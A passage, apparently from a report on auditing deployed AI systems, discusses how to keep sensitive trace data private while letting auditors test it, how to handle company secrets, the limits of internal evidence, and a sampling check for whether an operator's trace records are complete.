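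Interim data is also more sensitive than final answers. A trace from the housing assistant might contain a resident's savings, immigration status and earlier messages. Ojewale and colleagues suggest keeping only hashes and edited summaries in the main record, with the full text in a separate store under tighter control. This protects residents but limits what an auditor can test. An auditor can use a hash to prove that a passage supplied later is the one the model received, but not to check whether the passage stated the right deadline. Hashes also don't always hide short items such as phone numbers, because someone can hash every possible number until one matches.

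Companies also have secrets to protect. An organisation can share a signed reference that proves a record exists and hasn't changed, without revealing the record. But an auditor still needs to see the contents to judge whether a filter worked. Neumann and Singh also warn that publishing safety instructions could help attackers, so they favour controlled disclosure. An auditor could, for example, read the full traces on the operator's premises and publish only the findings.

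The greatest weakness of pipeline access is that the evidence comes from the organisation under audit. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) point out that outside auditors may lack essential data, while internal auditors have a conflict of interest. They recommend that outsiders interview everyone involved, from managers to users, and examine the data and test results. They tried this on a document-tagging tool at a private company and a tool that a public agency uses to allocate housing resources. They applied the method themselves, so other auditors may find it harder to use.

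An auditor can at least check whether the operator's records are complete. Suppose the auditor sends the housing assistant 50 questions from ordinary accounts and later asks for all traces from that week. If the operator had lost or removed 5% of the traces at random, there is a 92% chance (1 − 0.95⁵⁰) that at least one of the auditor's would be missing. An operator that removed only embarrassing answers would be harder to catch, because the auditor would notice only if its own questions had produced some. The auditor should therefore include questions that have caused trouble before, and compare each answer it received with the one in the trace.
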